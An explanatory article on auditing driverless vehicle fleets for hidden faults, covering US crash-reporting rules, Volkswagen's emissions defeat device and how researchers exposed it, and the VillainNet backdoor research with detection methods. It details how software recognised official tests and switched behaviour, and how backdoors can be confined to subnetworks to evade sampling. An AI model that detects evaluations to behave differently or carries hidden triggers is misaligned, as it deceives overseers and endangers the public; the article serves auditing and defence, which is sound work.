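# Detecting and Auditing Hidden Malicious or Failing Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets

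## How a driverless fleet can do harm without anyone noticing

A driverless fleet is a group of vehicles that run the same driving software under one operator or manufacturer, with nobody at the wheel. The best-known fleets are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers in cities in the United States and China. Because every car runs the same program, a fault or a deliberately planted behaviour can be present in thousands of vehicles and still appear only under rare conditions. Traffic policing and vehicle testing developed around individual cars and drivers, and they are poorly suited to finding such problems. Company engineers, regulators, academic researchers and the owners of roadside cameras have all helped look for them.

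### What the software does

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does all of the driving, with no human watching the road, within stated conditions such as a mapped district or a range of weather. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, divide the job into layers. The ones that matter most here run in a loop, many times a second:

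1. Localisation works out the car's position and heading on a detailed digital map.
2. Perception turns sensor readings into a picture of the scene (that shape is a cyclist, that one a parked van), and prediction estimates where each road user will go next.
3. Planning chooses a path and a speed, given the traffic rules, the signals and the predictions.
4. Control converts the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking.

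An error early in the loop passes to the later stages. If perception misclassifies a child as a shadow, planning can compute a smooth path through the child, and control will follow that path accurately.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe machine learning as predominant in localisation, perception and planning, and as playing a smaller part in control. An engineer can search hand-written code for the line that handles stopped school buses, but a trained network is a very large set of numbers with no such line. An auditor therefore mostly has to infer how the network will behave from what it does.

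When an ADS cannot continue, it is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Whether that is safe depends a good deal on where the car stops.

Cars with driver assistance can look like driverless ones, but a human remains the driver and must supervise while the system steers and brakes. That person can also detect faults, for example by noticing late braking, and may complain about them. In a robotaxi, the only person present is a passenger, who is often looking at a phone, and sometimes the car is empty. The vehicle's own records partly make up for the lack of a supervisor. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, explains in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that an automated driving system (ADS) tends to have relatively advanced data recording, whereas the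 maker of a driver-assistance system may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. A driverless fleet therefore produces plenty of evidence, but the operator holds nearly all of it.

Two channels connect the cars in a fleet. One is over-the-air updates, new software sent wirelessly, which let a company change how every car drives without bringing any of them in. The same channel that delivers a repair can also deliver a new fault or an intruder's code. The other is remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise a driverless vehicle when it is unsure what to do, such as whether it may pass a lorry blocking the lane. The car normally still does the driving, but the distinction between advising and driving is not always clear. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla had filed an ADS crash report classed as a remote operator collision.

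Both channels need a working network. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of Chinese technology company Baidu, updated its user terms in August 2026. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), the terms list network failure, interrupted communications, hacking and power failure as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

### How large the fleets are

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading US operator. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put its fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, gave an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. These are press figures, and Waymo does not publish exact numbers, as Herger (2026) pointed out in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* when the service reached 13 metropolitan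 areas. Its California ride counts are more reliable because a state regulator publishes them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day.

Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October 2026. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an account of Baidu's quarterly results, reports that its cars had covered more than 390 million kilometres under automation by the end of that month, about 34 million of them in the third quarter. Only part of that distance was driverless. FintecDaily cites the previous quarter's results, in which more than 240 million of more than 350 million kilometres were fully driverless. The fleet's size is available only as a minimum, which FintecDaily puts at 1,000 vehicles.

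Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the Cybercab population at 1,000 but describes the number in service that day as small. Tesla also runs Model Y cars as robotaxis, but the size of that fleet is uncertain. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, as Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reported. The size of its fleet is also uncertain.

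### Three origins of hidden harm

The most common cause is an unintended fault, such as a coding mistake, a missing rule, an outdated map or a server outage. For example, in 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Such a fault becomes a hidden failure when normal testing and reporting do not show it.

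Official tests could miss harmful behaviour because they use standard dummies and scenarios that manufacturers know in advance. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that engineers could tune a system to react to the standard targets while it still fails to react to pedestrians with different clothing and appearance. Optimising for the test would be enough to cause this, even if nobody intended to cheat.

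Harm can also come from behaviour that someone deliberately hid in the vehicle. What that person can do depends on how much of the system they control. A manufacturer controls the whole program and can install a defeat device, software that recognises an official test and obeys the law only during the test. A supplier controls only one part, but if that part is a trained model, the supplier can leave a backdoor in it. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen condition, called the trigger, appears, such as a particular sticker on a road sign. An intruder starts with no control and must get in through the update channel, the remote-assistance link or the data on which the company trains its models.

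The remaining possibility is a harmful behaviour that the model learned without anyone choosing it. Suppose a company trains its planner on recordings of human drivers, most of whom roll slowly through stop signs when the junction looks empty. The planner may learn to do the same, even though nothing in the training process has broken down. The line between this and an ordinary fault is blurred, since somebody could have checked the recordings, but the distinction is useful in an audit because investigators won't find a faulty line of code or a person responsible for writing the rule.

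None of the best-known failures of driverless road fleets has been confirmed as a case of this third kind. But such cases could have gone unrecognised, because operators seldom publish which component failed and a bystander cannot tell a learned behaviour from a coding error. When Apollo Go's cars returned to the Chinese city of Wuhan in August 2026, four months after a mass stoppage there, the company had still not disclosed the specific cause, FintecDaily noted. For now, the case for taking learned harm seriously rests on how engineers build these systems rather than on a documented incident on the road.

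Harmful behaviour and its concealment are separate problems that call for different tools. A defeat device combines the two, because the program itself hides the harmful behaviour. In other cases the harm is an accident and people conceal it afterwards, as when staff leave the worst part out of an account to a regulator or a lawyer marks a record confidential. Testing and inspecting the software can reveal dangerous behaviour, but to discover that a company withheld something, an investigator needs a record the company does not control, such as a bystander's video or a hospital file.

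### One program in every car

Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, so if one misreads a temporary sign, the next may still read it correctly. If a fleet's software misreads the sign, every car running that version is liable to misread it whenever the same conditions recur. An outage in a shared service can also disable many cars in the same minute.

A large fleet also meets rare situations regularly. If a situation arises once in 100,000 rides, somebody who makes 1,000 car trips a year would meet it about once a century. At Waymo's September volume in California, it would arise about 15 times a month. If the software handles it badly each time, the 15 dangerous acts will probably happen on different streets in front of different witnesses, and each will look like a one-off to the person who saw it. Recognising the pattern requires pooling the events, which the operator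 can do from its logs but an outsider usually cannot.

The same uniformity helps an auditor. A researcher who reproduces a fault in one car has strong evidence about every car with the same software and hardware, and a single correction can reach all of them. But a fleet may mix hardware generations or receive an update in stages, and a planted behaviour could activate only in one place or in one particular vehicle. Updates can also make findings out of date, because the version studied in March may no longer be in use by April. An auditor therefore needs to know which version each car ran on which day.

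### What a US regulator sees by default

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards but does not approve vehicles before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors much more than driving. In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described a plan for tests of "behavioral competencies", which the agency hopes to complete within the current presidential term, according to Claims Journal. No federal rule yet requires an operator to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. NHTSA proposed a voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles but withdrew it in 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

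So the agency mostly investigates after problems appear. Its investigators screen complaints, crash reports and press coverage. If a pattern worries them, they usually open a preliminary evaluation and demand records from the company. They can upgrade that to an engineering analysis, in which they gather more data and sometimes run physical tests. Some inquiries are narrower. On the day the Cybercab entered service, NHTSA opened an "audit query" into the technical data behind Tesla's certification, and said public information had prompted it.

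An investigation may close without action or end in a recall, in which the manufacturer formally admits a safety defect and provides a remedy. Most companies issue a recall before NHTSA forces them to. If a company refuses, NHTSA can issue a formal decision and order a recall, which the company can fight in court. A manufacturer that concludes a safety defect exists must tell NHTSA within five working days, whether or not anyone is investigating. For a driverless fleet, the remedy may be only a software update, so recalled robotaxis may not have to be taken off the road.

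The main automatic source of information is the Standing General Order, which makes companies report certain crashes involving an ADS or driver assistance. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It binds only the companies it names, currently 106. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended, and the deadline depends on the outcome:

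- Within five calendar days of learning of it, the company must report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or sets off an air bag. For an ADS, a crash after which any vehicle needs a tow also belongs here.
- By the 15th of the following month, the company must report other ADS crashes with expected property damage above $1,000. Below that sum it must still report if its own car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

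The 2025 amendment relaxed the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Other parts of the order are strict. The clock starts at an allegation, even an unverified one that reaches the company through a news story, and late or untruthful reporting can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

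Everything hangs on the definition of a crash. NHTSA requires a physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. The automated car need not be the one that hits something, but something has to be hit. Applied to a robotaxi in driverless service, the rules work out as follows:

| Event | Report due |
|---|---|
| The robotaxi strikes a cyclist | Within five days |
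| It swerves, two other cars collide, and an air bag opens in one of them | Within five days |
| It scrapes a parked car and causes $300 of damage | By the 15th of the next month |
| Another driver bumps it while it stands still: $300 of damage, no injury | None |
| It passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody | None |
| It blocks an ambulance without touching it | None |

The last row describes a real problem. In July 2026 NHTSA said that driverless vehicles were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and it gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). Morrison spoke of a "clear pattern" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*). A patient can die if an ambulance is delayed, yet the order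 would not have produced a report of the delay. NHTSA may still investigate events that don't involve a crash, and it acted here, but it has to learn of them some other way.

Commenters raised this gap with NHTSA in spring 2026, when the order's paperwork came up for renewal. In its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published that May, the agency kept the order in its current form. It declined to require reports of near misses, citing the burden on industry, and said it also draws on consumer complaints and media reports. That choice is defensible for sorting crashes by urgency but poor for finding hidden behaviour, because a near miss is often the only sign of a fault before somebody gets hurt.

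NHTSA also declined to collect fleet mileage, so the public reports lack a measure of exposure. Exposure is the number of miles driven or of encounters with a given situation, and without it readers cannot tell whether ten crashes is a bad record or an excellent one. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, including the narrative of what happened. The order therefore provides only limited in-service monitoring, which is the collection and reporting of safety data from vehicles on the road. The United Nations rules on automated driving require more. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and the public could argue for a wider scope when the agency publishes a draft.

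## Volkswagen's emissions software: a fleet programmed to recognise a test

Volkswagen's emissions software is the best-documented case of deliberate hidden behaviour in road vehicles. *Sorting on the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal* (2019) recounts that the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with a defeat device that kept the exhaust clean only during official emissions tests. The cars all had human drivers, and the harm was air pollution rather than crashes, but the case is relevant to driverless fleets because one concealed program ran in millions of vehicles and let them pass official tests for years. An auditor of an ADS could also try the methods that exposed the device.

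The pollutant was nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs. Volkswagen's share of the harm is hard to isolate. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2017), a non-profit research group, linked about 1,100 US deaths in 2015 to excess NOx from diesel vehicles of every make. Heavy vehicles caused ten times as much of this harm as light ones, which leaves roughly 100 deaths for diesel cars and vans of all makes.

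### How the software recognised a test

In a laboratory emissions test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays put. A driver follows an official schedule that sets the car's speed for each second. The US city schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Regulators publish these schedules so that anyone can repeat the test, but a manufacturer can program them into the car.

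*Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) shows that US and EU law define a defeat device in nearly the same words, as a component that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect. US law allows exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage. Manufacturers must declare such devices when they apply for approval, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treated Volkswagen's undeclared ones as illegal.

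Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, reconstructed the device from engine software and technical documents. The documents call it the "customer-specific acoustic condition", a name that suggests engine noise. It worked in this order:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were so wide (−50 to 140 °C for the temperatures) that almost any start put the car in its clean test mode.
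2. The software then tracked the time and the distance driven. For each of up to seven test profiles it stored an upper and a lower limit on how far the car should have travelled by any given moment.
3. If the car left one of these corridors, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the journey.
4. Once the car had left every corridor at least once, the software switched to road mode. A timer or a count of engine revolutions could also trigger the switch.

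The corridor for the US city schedule stayed within 4.2 km of the real schedule. A motorist driving at 120 km/h covers the test's full distance in nine minutes instead of 31, and so leaves the corridor early.

The software treated every drive as a test until the evidence ruled that out. Misclassifying a test as ordinary driving could have exposed the scheme, while the opposite error only kept emissions low for longer than necessary.

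Accounts of the scandal often mention that the software checked whether the steering wheel had turned, since nobody needs to turn it on a dynamometer. Contag and colleagues found distance corridors in software dated as early as May 2007, but they found the steering check in only four of the versions they scanned, apparently all released on 3 December 2014 for the Passat. Those four versions also matched far more official test schedules than the others did. With that many corridors, an ordinary trip could easily fit one by accident, and a turned wheel would help the software distinguish the trip from a test. California's air regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by December 2014, so the company was refining the device during the inquiry.

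In road mode the engine used a different set of stored values, including one that controlled how much exhaust gas flowed back into the engine. Recirculating more exhaust cuts NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to New York State's complaint against Volkswagen, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, against a required 120,000. Allowing higher NOx emissions on the road therefore made this expensive part last longer. The software could also alter fuel injection, and in some cases the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

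### Three cars on the road

Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the West Virginia University engineers whose study exposed the gap, say that representatives of the instrument maker Horiba first contacted them in November 2012 about a request from the ICCT. The ICCT wanted to know how European-designed diesels sold in the United States behaved in everyday driving. The engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

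In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) describe testing three diesel cars. They checked the cars for fault codes, found none, and fitted each with a Horiba portable emissions measurement system, which analyses exhaust gas while the car is moving. The cars drove five Californian routes, including motorway, city streets and a mountain road, and one car also covered nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The two cars with the highest road emissions also went through the official test at the regulator's laboratory in El Monte. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that those two were Volkswagens.

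| Car | NOx treatment | NOx on the road | NOx in the official test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen A | Storage catalyst | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, below the limit |
| Volkswagen B | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, below the limit |
| Third car | Urea injection | At or below the limit, but about 10 times above it on the mountain road | No laboratory result reported |

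The limit is about 0.043 g/km. Cold starts could not explain the excess, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less. The third car's results also showed that a diesel with urea injection could stay within the limit on most of the routes.

Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating. Exhaust measurements can show that a car's emissions differ between the laboratory and the road, but not why. Thiruvengadam (2019), another member of the team, credited the California regulator with taking the work forward from there. Volkswagen admitted the false test results to US authorities shortly before the scandal became public, and the EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. That was 16 months after the university's report and more than eight years after the distance corridors first appeared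 in the software.

### Finding the device in the code

Contag and colleagues wanted to know exactly what the software did and how widely Volkswagen had used it. They obtained most of the engine software from the company's portal for repair shops, which carries official updates. They took technical documents from forums where enthusiasts trade engine-tuning files. They could not be certain the documents were genuine, but checked key parts against the code.

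They then wrote CurveDiff, a program that searches firmware, the software stored in the engine controller. The controller has a standard function that reads a value off a stored curve. CurveDiff looked for pairs of calls to that function that used the same elapsed time but different curves, and whose results set upper and lower bounds on the distance driven. It then compared those curves with known emissions test schedules. A manufacturer would struggle to give an innocent reason for engine software that checks whether a drive matches an official test.

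Contag and colleagues analysed 926 firmware images (complete copies of a controller's software) and found a potential defeat device in 406. A summary quoted in jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017) puts the number of completed analyses at 924 and adds that 333 of the 406 images had at least one active test profile. This matters because a car may carry the detection code with its settings switched off. In 247 images, the team confirmed that the detection result changed the exhaust recirculation settings.

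CurveDiff searched for distance curves, a mechanism the researchers already knew about. It would have missed the simpler mechanism they found when they examined a Fiat 500X by hand, which relied on a timer. This reduced the cleaning of the car's NOx catalyst 1,600 seconds after the engine started, which is about as long as the standard tests last. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test, and had not acknowledged a defeat device when the paper appeared.

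Both cars used engine controllers from the supplier Bosch. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had written the code for both devices and that the carmakers had enabled it by choosing the settings. They found no sign that the carmakers had written any of the controller code. Felix Domke, a co-author, later examined dozens of engine controllers. Domke and Burger report in *10 years of Dieselgate* that courts eventually judged the suspicious logic to be a defeat device more often than not.

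### Who answered for it

In October 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a US settlement of about $15 billion covering some 480,000 cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and accepted a further $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. US courts sent two employees to prison, an engineer for 40 months and a manager for seven years. By May 2025 the scandal had cost Volkswagen about €33 billion by its own count, according to the German news agency report *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025).

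In Germany the regional court in Braunschweig took almost four years to try the first group of managers. On 26 May 2025 it convicted all four of fraud:

- The longest sentence, a prison term of four and a half years, went to the man who had led diesel engine development.
- The man once in charge of drive electronics got a prison term of two years and seven months.
- A former head of department received a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. He had been the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to US authorities.
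- The Volkswagen brand's former board member for development, the most senior of the four, received a suspended sentence of one year and three months.

The court put the damage at about €2.1 billion. It held each man responsible from when he learned of the software. The defendants called themselves scapegoats, and the presiding judge partly supported them, saying others with key roles had never been charged. The judge also accused some witnesses of deliberately giving false or vague evidence. idowa's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026) noted that an appeal was still pending in late November 2026, so the verdict was not yet final.

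Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, resigned within days of the disclosure and denies responsibility. Prosecutors allege that he knew of the illegal software by May 2014 (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*), the month the West Virginia team finished its report. The court provisionally halted his trial on health grounds in July 2025 (The Week, 2025, *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn*).

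A case in Munich against managers of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, has ended. Particle.news' *Germany’s Top Court Upholds Conviction of Ex-Audi Chief Stadler in Diesel Scandal* reports that the Federal Court of Justice upheld the 2023 fraud convictions of Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, and two others. All three had received suspended sentences, and Stadler also had to pay €1.1 million.

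Volkswagen's own claims against its former leaders remain unsettled. In 2021 it agreed to accept €11.2 million from Winterkorn and €4.1 million from Stadler. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the shareholders' approval of the settlements might be void, because Volkswagen had not let shareholders ask about the two men's assets (Insurance Journal, *Volkswagen Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO*, 2025). In October 2026 an appeal court in Celle declared the approval of Stadler's settlement ineffective (ntv, *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler*, 2026). Autohaus' *Dieselskandal* puts Stadler's share of the damage at roughly €300 million, far more than the €4.1 million settlement.

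The last of the Braunschweig trials opened on 24 November 2026 against six former managers and employees. Prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the device and failing to stop the production and sale of more than nine million cars. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028, more than 13 years after the disclosure, and the defendants are presumed innocent. A similar charge would easily apply to a driverless fleet if an executive knew about a dangerous behaviour and left the cars in service, even without having ordered it. If a model had learned the behaviour without anyone noticing, however, prosecutors would have no such knowledge to prove.

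### Tests that a car cannot recognise

European officials had begun to move away from purely laboratory testing before the scandal. ICCT (2014) mentions a European Commission working group that was preparing to add road tests to the approval of new cars. Those tests became compulsory for new models in September 2017. A week after its notice of violation, the US EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under other driving conditions to look for defeat devices.

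Traffic, weather and hills vary from one road run to the next, so the cause of a high reading can be disputed. One compromise is to alter the official test schedule slightly. Under a rule computer scientists call robust cleanness, if the speed stays within a set distance of the official schedule, the emissions must stay within a set distance of the official result. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes two such variations, both within 15 km/h of the European schedule. The first changed one car's NOx emissions by about 24 mg/km, while the second raised them by 404 mg/km, to 3.24 times the official result. Such a large increase after a small change in the schedule is strong grounds for suspicion, although an investigator would still need the code to prove intent.

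Since September 2020, EU law has also required national authorities to check vehicles already on the market, as well as the examples that manufacturers submit for approval. A manufacturer can prepare a car for an approval test, but it has much less control over one that a customer has owned for three years. According to ICCT (2020), more data from everyday driving could reveal undiscovered defeat devices, unreported defects and tampering by owners.

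### How far the comparison with driving goes

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) identifies three necessary parts of a defeat device: a means of detecting the test, a switch in behaviour, and a resulting gap between the test and normal use. An automated driving system (ADS) could have all three. It would recognise a test track from its cameras, map and satellite position far more reliably than Volkswagen's software recognised a dynamometer from distance and steering angle.

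A gap between behaviour in tests and on the road would be harder to measure for driving than for emissions. An instrument can measure NOx as a single figure with a legal limit, but bad driving has no equivalent. A tester could record how much room a car leaves cyclists, for example, but would have to choose that measure in advance, and a manufacturer could cheat on another. Altering the test slightly also gives less certain results. Moving a pedestrian half a metre may change whether the car should brake, so an abrupt change in behaviour is not suspicious in itself.

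How often the hidden behaviour occurs matters even more. Volkswagen's device saved wear on the filter only if the cars emitted excess pollution during much of their ordinary driving, so three cars were enough to expose the problem. A robotaxi company that wanted faster trips might similarly program its cars to stop fully at stop signs on a test track but roll through them in town. The cars would have to do this often for the company to benefit, and a few observers with cameras could document it within days. Sabotage, however, can succeed without happening often. If a planted behaviour appears in one encounter out of 100,000, a road study on the West Virginia scale would almost certainly miss it. Even 300 test runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about one in 100, at the usual 95% confidence.

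Code inspection is only partly applicable to an ADS. CurveDiff worked because the defeat device had a recognisable form, a pair of curves around a known schedule. A trained network contains no such recognisable code, so finding planted behaviour of the kind that the VillainNet research demonstrates requires other tools. But an ADS also contains a good deal of ordinary code around its networks. If a manufacturer put the switch there, an auditor could find it by reading the program.

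Getting hold of the program may be the greater obstacle. Contag and colleagues relied on a repair-shop portal and hobbyists to get it, whereas a robotaxi operator that maintains its own cars has no reason to give its software to anyone outside. An over-the-air update could also remove a planted behaviour from a driverless fleet overnight, which would protect the public but leave nothing in the cars to examine. In contrast, many German diesels still had the defeat device in 2019 even though the repair was compulsory, so the evidence remained in the cars for years. An auditor of a driverless fleet would need archived copies of every software release, stored where the operator cannot alter them.

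## VillainNet and other planted backdoors: what inspecting the model can find

An auditor may miss a backdoor even with a full copy of the driving model, which can be run on any image and whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can all be read. The backdoor lies in those weights and reacts to a trigger that only the attacker knows. Volkswagen's defeat device, by contrast, was ordinary code that reacted to a published test schedule.

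An ordinary accuracy test measures how often a model correctly labels images it did not see in training. Suppose an attacker has taught a sign recogniser to read any sign with a certain yellow sticker as a speed limit. If none of 10,000 test photographs shows the sticker, the model will score as well as a clean one, and even if one does, the score will drop by only 0.01 percentage points, which nobody will notice. Adding more photographs of the same kind hardly helps, because the attacker will choose a trigger that almost never appears in normal traffic.

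### The VillainNet experiments

*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli et al., 2025) studies SuperNets, a type of model that is harder to audit. A SuperNet is one large network from which a computer can select smaller subnetworks at runtime. A car might use a slow, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly through a storm and a faster, less accurate one in sunshine. The subnetworks share their weights, so a single model can contain up to 10^19 of them.

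A backdoor planted in one subnetwork tends to spread to the others because they share weights. When researchers planted a conventional backdoor, it appeared in all 1,000 subnetworks they sampled, so testing any one of them would have exposed it. VillainNet instead confines the backdoor to a chosen subnetwork and some that resemble it. The attacker could be an insider, an intruder on the training servers or the publisher of a ready-made model that a company downloads.

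The team tested two SuperNet architectures, OFAMobileNetV3 and OFAResNet, on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The trigger was a small coloured square. They targeted six subnetworks for each combination of architecture and dataset, which gave 24 settings.

The headline success rate of about 99% is the share of triggered images for which the target subnetwork gave the attacker's chosen answer. Half of the 24 settings reached 99%, and the traffic-sign settings ranged from 75% to 99.6%. On normal sign images, the target subnetworks were still 94 to 96% accurate, compared with about 96% for a clean model. Most of the other subnetworks checked gave the attacker's answer about as often as expected by chance, but there were exceptions, including one that gave it for 72% of triggered images.

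The experiments used image classifiers without a vehicle. A misread sign might not change how a car drives, since the car may also have the speed limit on its map. Oygenblik and colleagues did not try the attack on any production system, and they acknowledge that an attacker would need to know a lot about the target system to tie a subnetwork to a particular driving condition.

Georgia Tech went much further in its press release, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*. It said that VillainNet would give attackers "control of the targeted vehicle", that they could hold passengers hostage, and that any autonomous vehicle running on AI could be affected. The experiments do not support any of these claims. They covered only SuperNets, and neither the paper nor the press release names a robotaxi operator that uses one.

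### How many subnetworks a defender must test

If a defender samples subnetworks at random, the chance of finding the backdoor depends on the share of subnetworks that would reveal it. The total number of subnetworks hardly matters, just as a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger country. Georgia Tech emphasized the total when it also compared detection to finding a needle among 10 quintillion straws.

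The team measured that share for 12 versions of the attack, all on OFAMobileNetV3 with traffic signs. For each version, they drew 1,000 subnetworks at random and counted those with an attack success rate more than two standard deviations above the clean baseline. The counts ranged from 4 to 67. Dividing 1,000 by each count gives the average number of draws needed to find one such subnetwork, which ranged from 15 to 250. The paper's figure of 66 is the mean of these 12 averages.

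Testing that average number of subnetworks is not enough to be confident of finding the backdoor. If 1 subnetwork in 66 reveals it and every test is perfect, a defender who tests 66 has a 63% chance of finding it. Reaching 95% confidence takes 197 independent draws, the smallest n for which the chance of missing it every time, (65/66)^n, is below 0.05.

| Share of subnetworks that reveal the backdoor | Average draws to the first hit | Draws for 95% confidence |
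|---|---|---|
| 67 in 1,000 (easiest version) | 15 | 44 |
| 33 in 1,000 (average share) | 30 | 90 |
| 1 in 66 | 66 | 197 |
| 4 in 1,000 (hardest version) | 250 | 748 |

The paper's random draws fit this simple model, but the model's inputs are less certain. The share of 1 in 66 comes from averaging the waiting times of 12 versions, none of which had exactly that share. A few hard versions pull the average wait up to 66 draws, whereas the average share of 33 in 1,000 implies a wait of only about 30. The estimate for the hardest version rests on just four hits, so its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 in 1,000, and 95% confidence might take anywhere from 300 to 2,700 draws.

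The assumption of a perfect test is the weakest part, because Oygenblik and colleagues scored each subnetwork with the attacker's own trigger, which a real defender would not have. If the defender's test recognised only half of the affected subnetworks, the defender would need roughly twice as many samples.

However, a car does not pick its subnetworks at random, so an operator could log which ones its cars select and test those first. If there were 50, it could test them all and block the rest. Oygenblik and colleagues also note that a backdoor in a single subnetwork out of 10^19 would almost never become active, which gives the attacker a reason to spread it. The backdoors they spread over subnetworks that use similar amounts of computation were also the easiest to find, with an average of 59 in every 1,000 subnetworks revealing the backdoor.

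### Detection methods and their limits

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, takes each answer the model can give and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer for most images. In a clean model, every answer should need a fairly large patch. If one answer needs a far smaller patch than the others, that patch is probably close to a planted trigger.

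This works best for small, fixed triggers and for models with a short list of possible answers. GTSRB has 43 sign classes, so checking every class in 197 subnetworks would take 8,471 searches. A driving model that outputs a path has no such list, so the auditor would first have to decide which dangerous paths to search for.

Reconstruction has some theoretical support. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training data. Kaneko proved that if training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. Consistent with the proof, experiments on four language models found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. However, the defender needs full access to the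 model and inputs already known to contain the trigger or not. Before an incident, a fleet operator would probably have no examples containing the trigger.

Another approach is to monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from each image, while it runs. Some earlier filters discard any image that looks suspicious, but *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a car cannot ignore a road sign just because it has a strange sticker on it. The paper's method tries to recover the right answer instead. The paper found that a trigger often shifts the activations in a consistent direction, so the method subtracts that shift and lets the network finish its computation.

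On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, this brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of normal in more than half of the configurations. The worst result was 84.1%, compared with 97.5% on clean images. But the team calculated the shift from 100 pairs of images with and without a known trigger, and picked the best layer for each attack. Their version for unknown triggers still needs images that contain the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends examining several layers together, because some triggers are not clearly detectable in any single layer.

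A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Pruning deletes parts of the network that seem to do little on clean images, and retraining trains the network further on data the defender trusts. Either may work, but the defender cannot confirm that the backdoor is gone without knowing the trigger. Both methods change the model, so the operator would have to repeat the model's safety tests.

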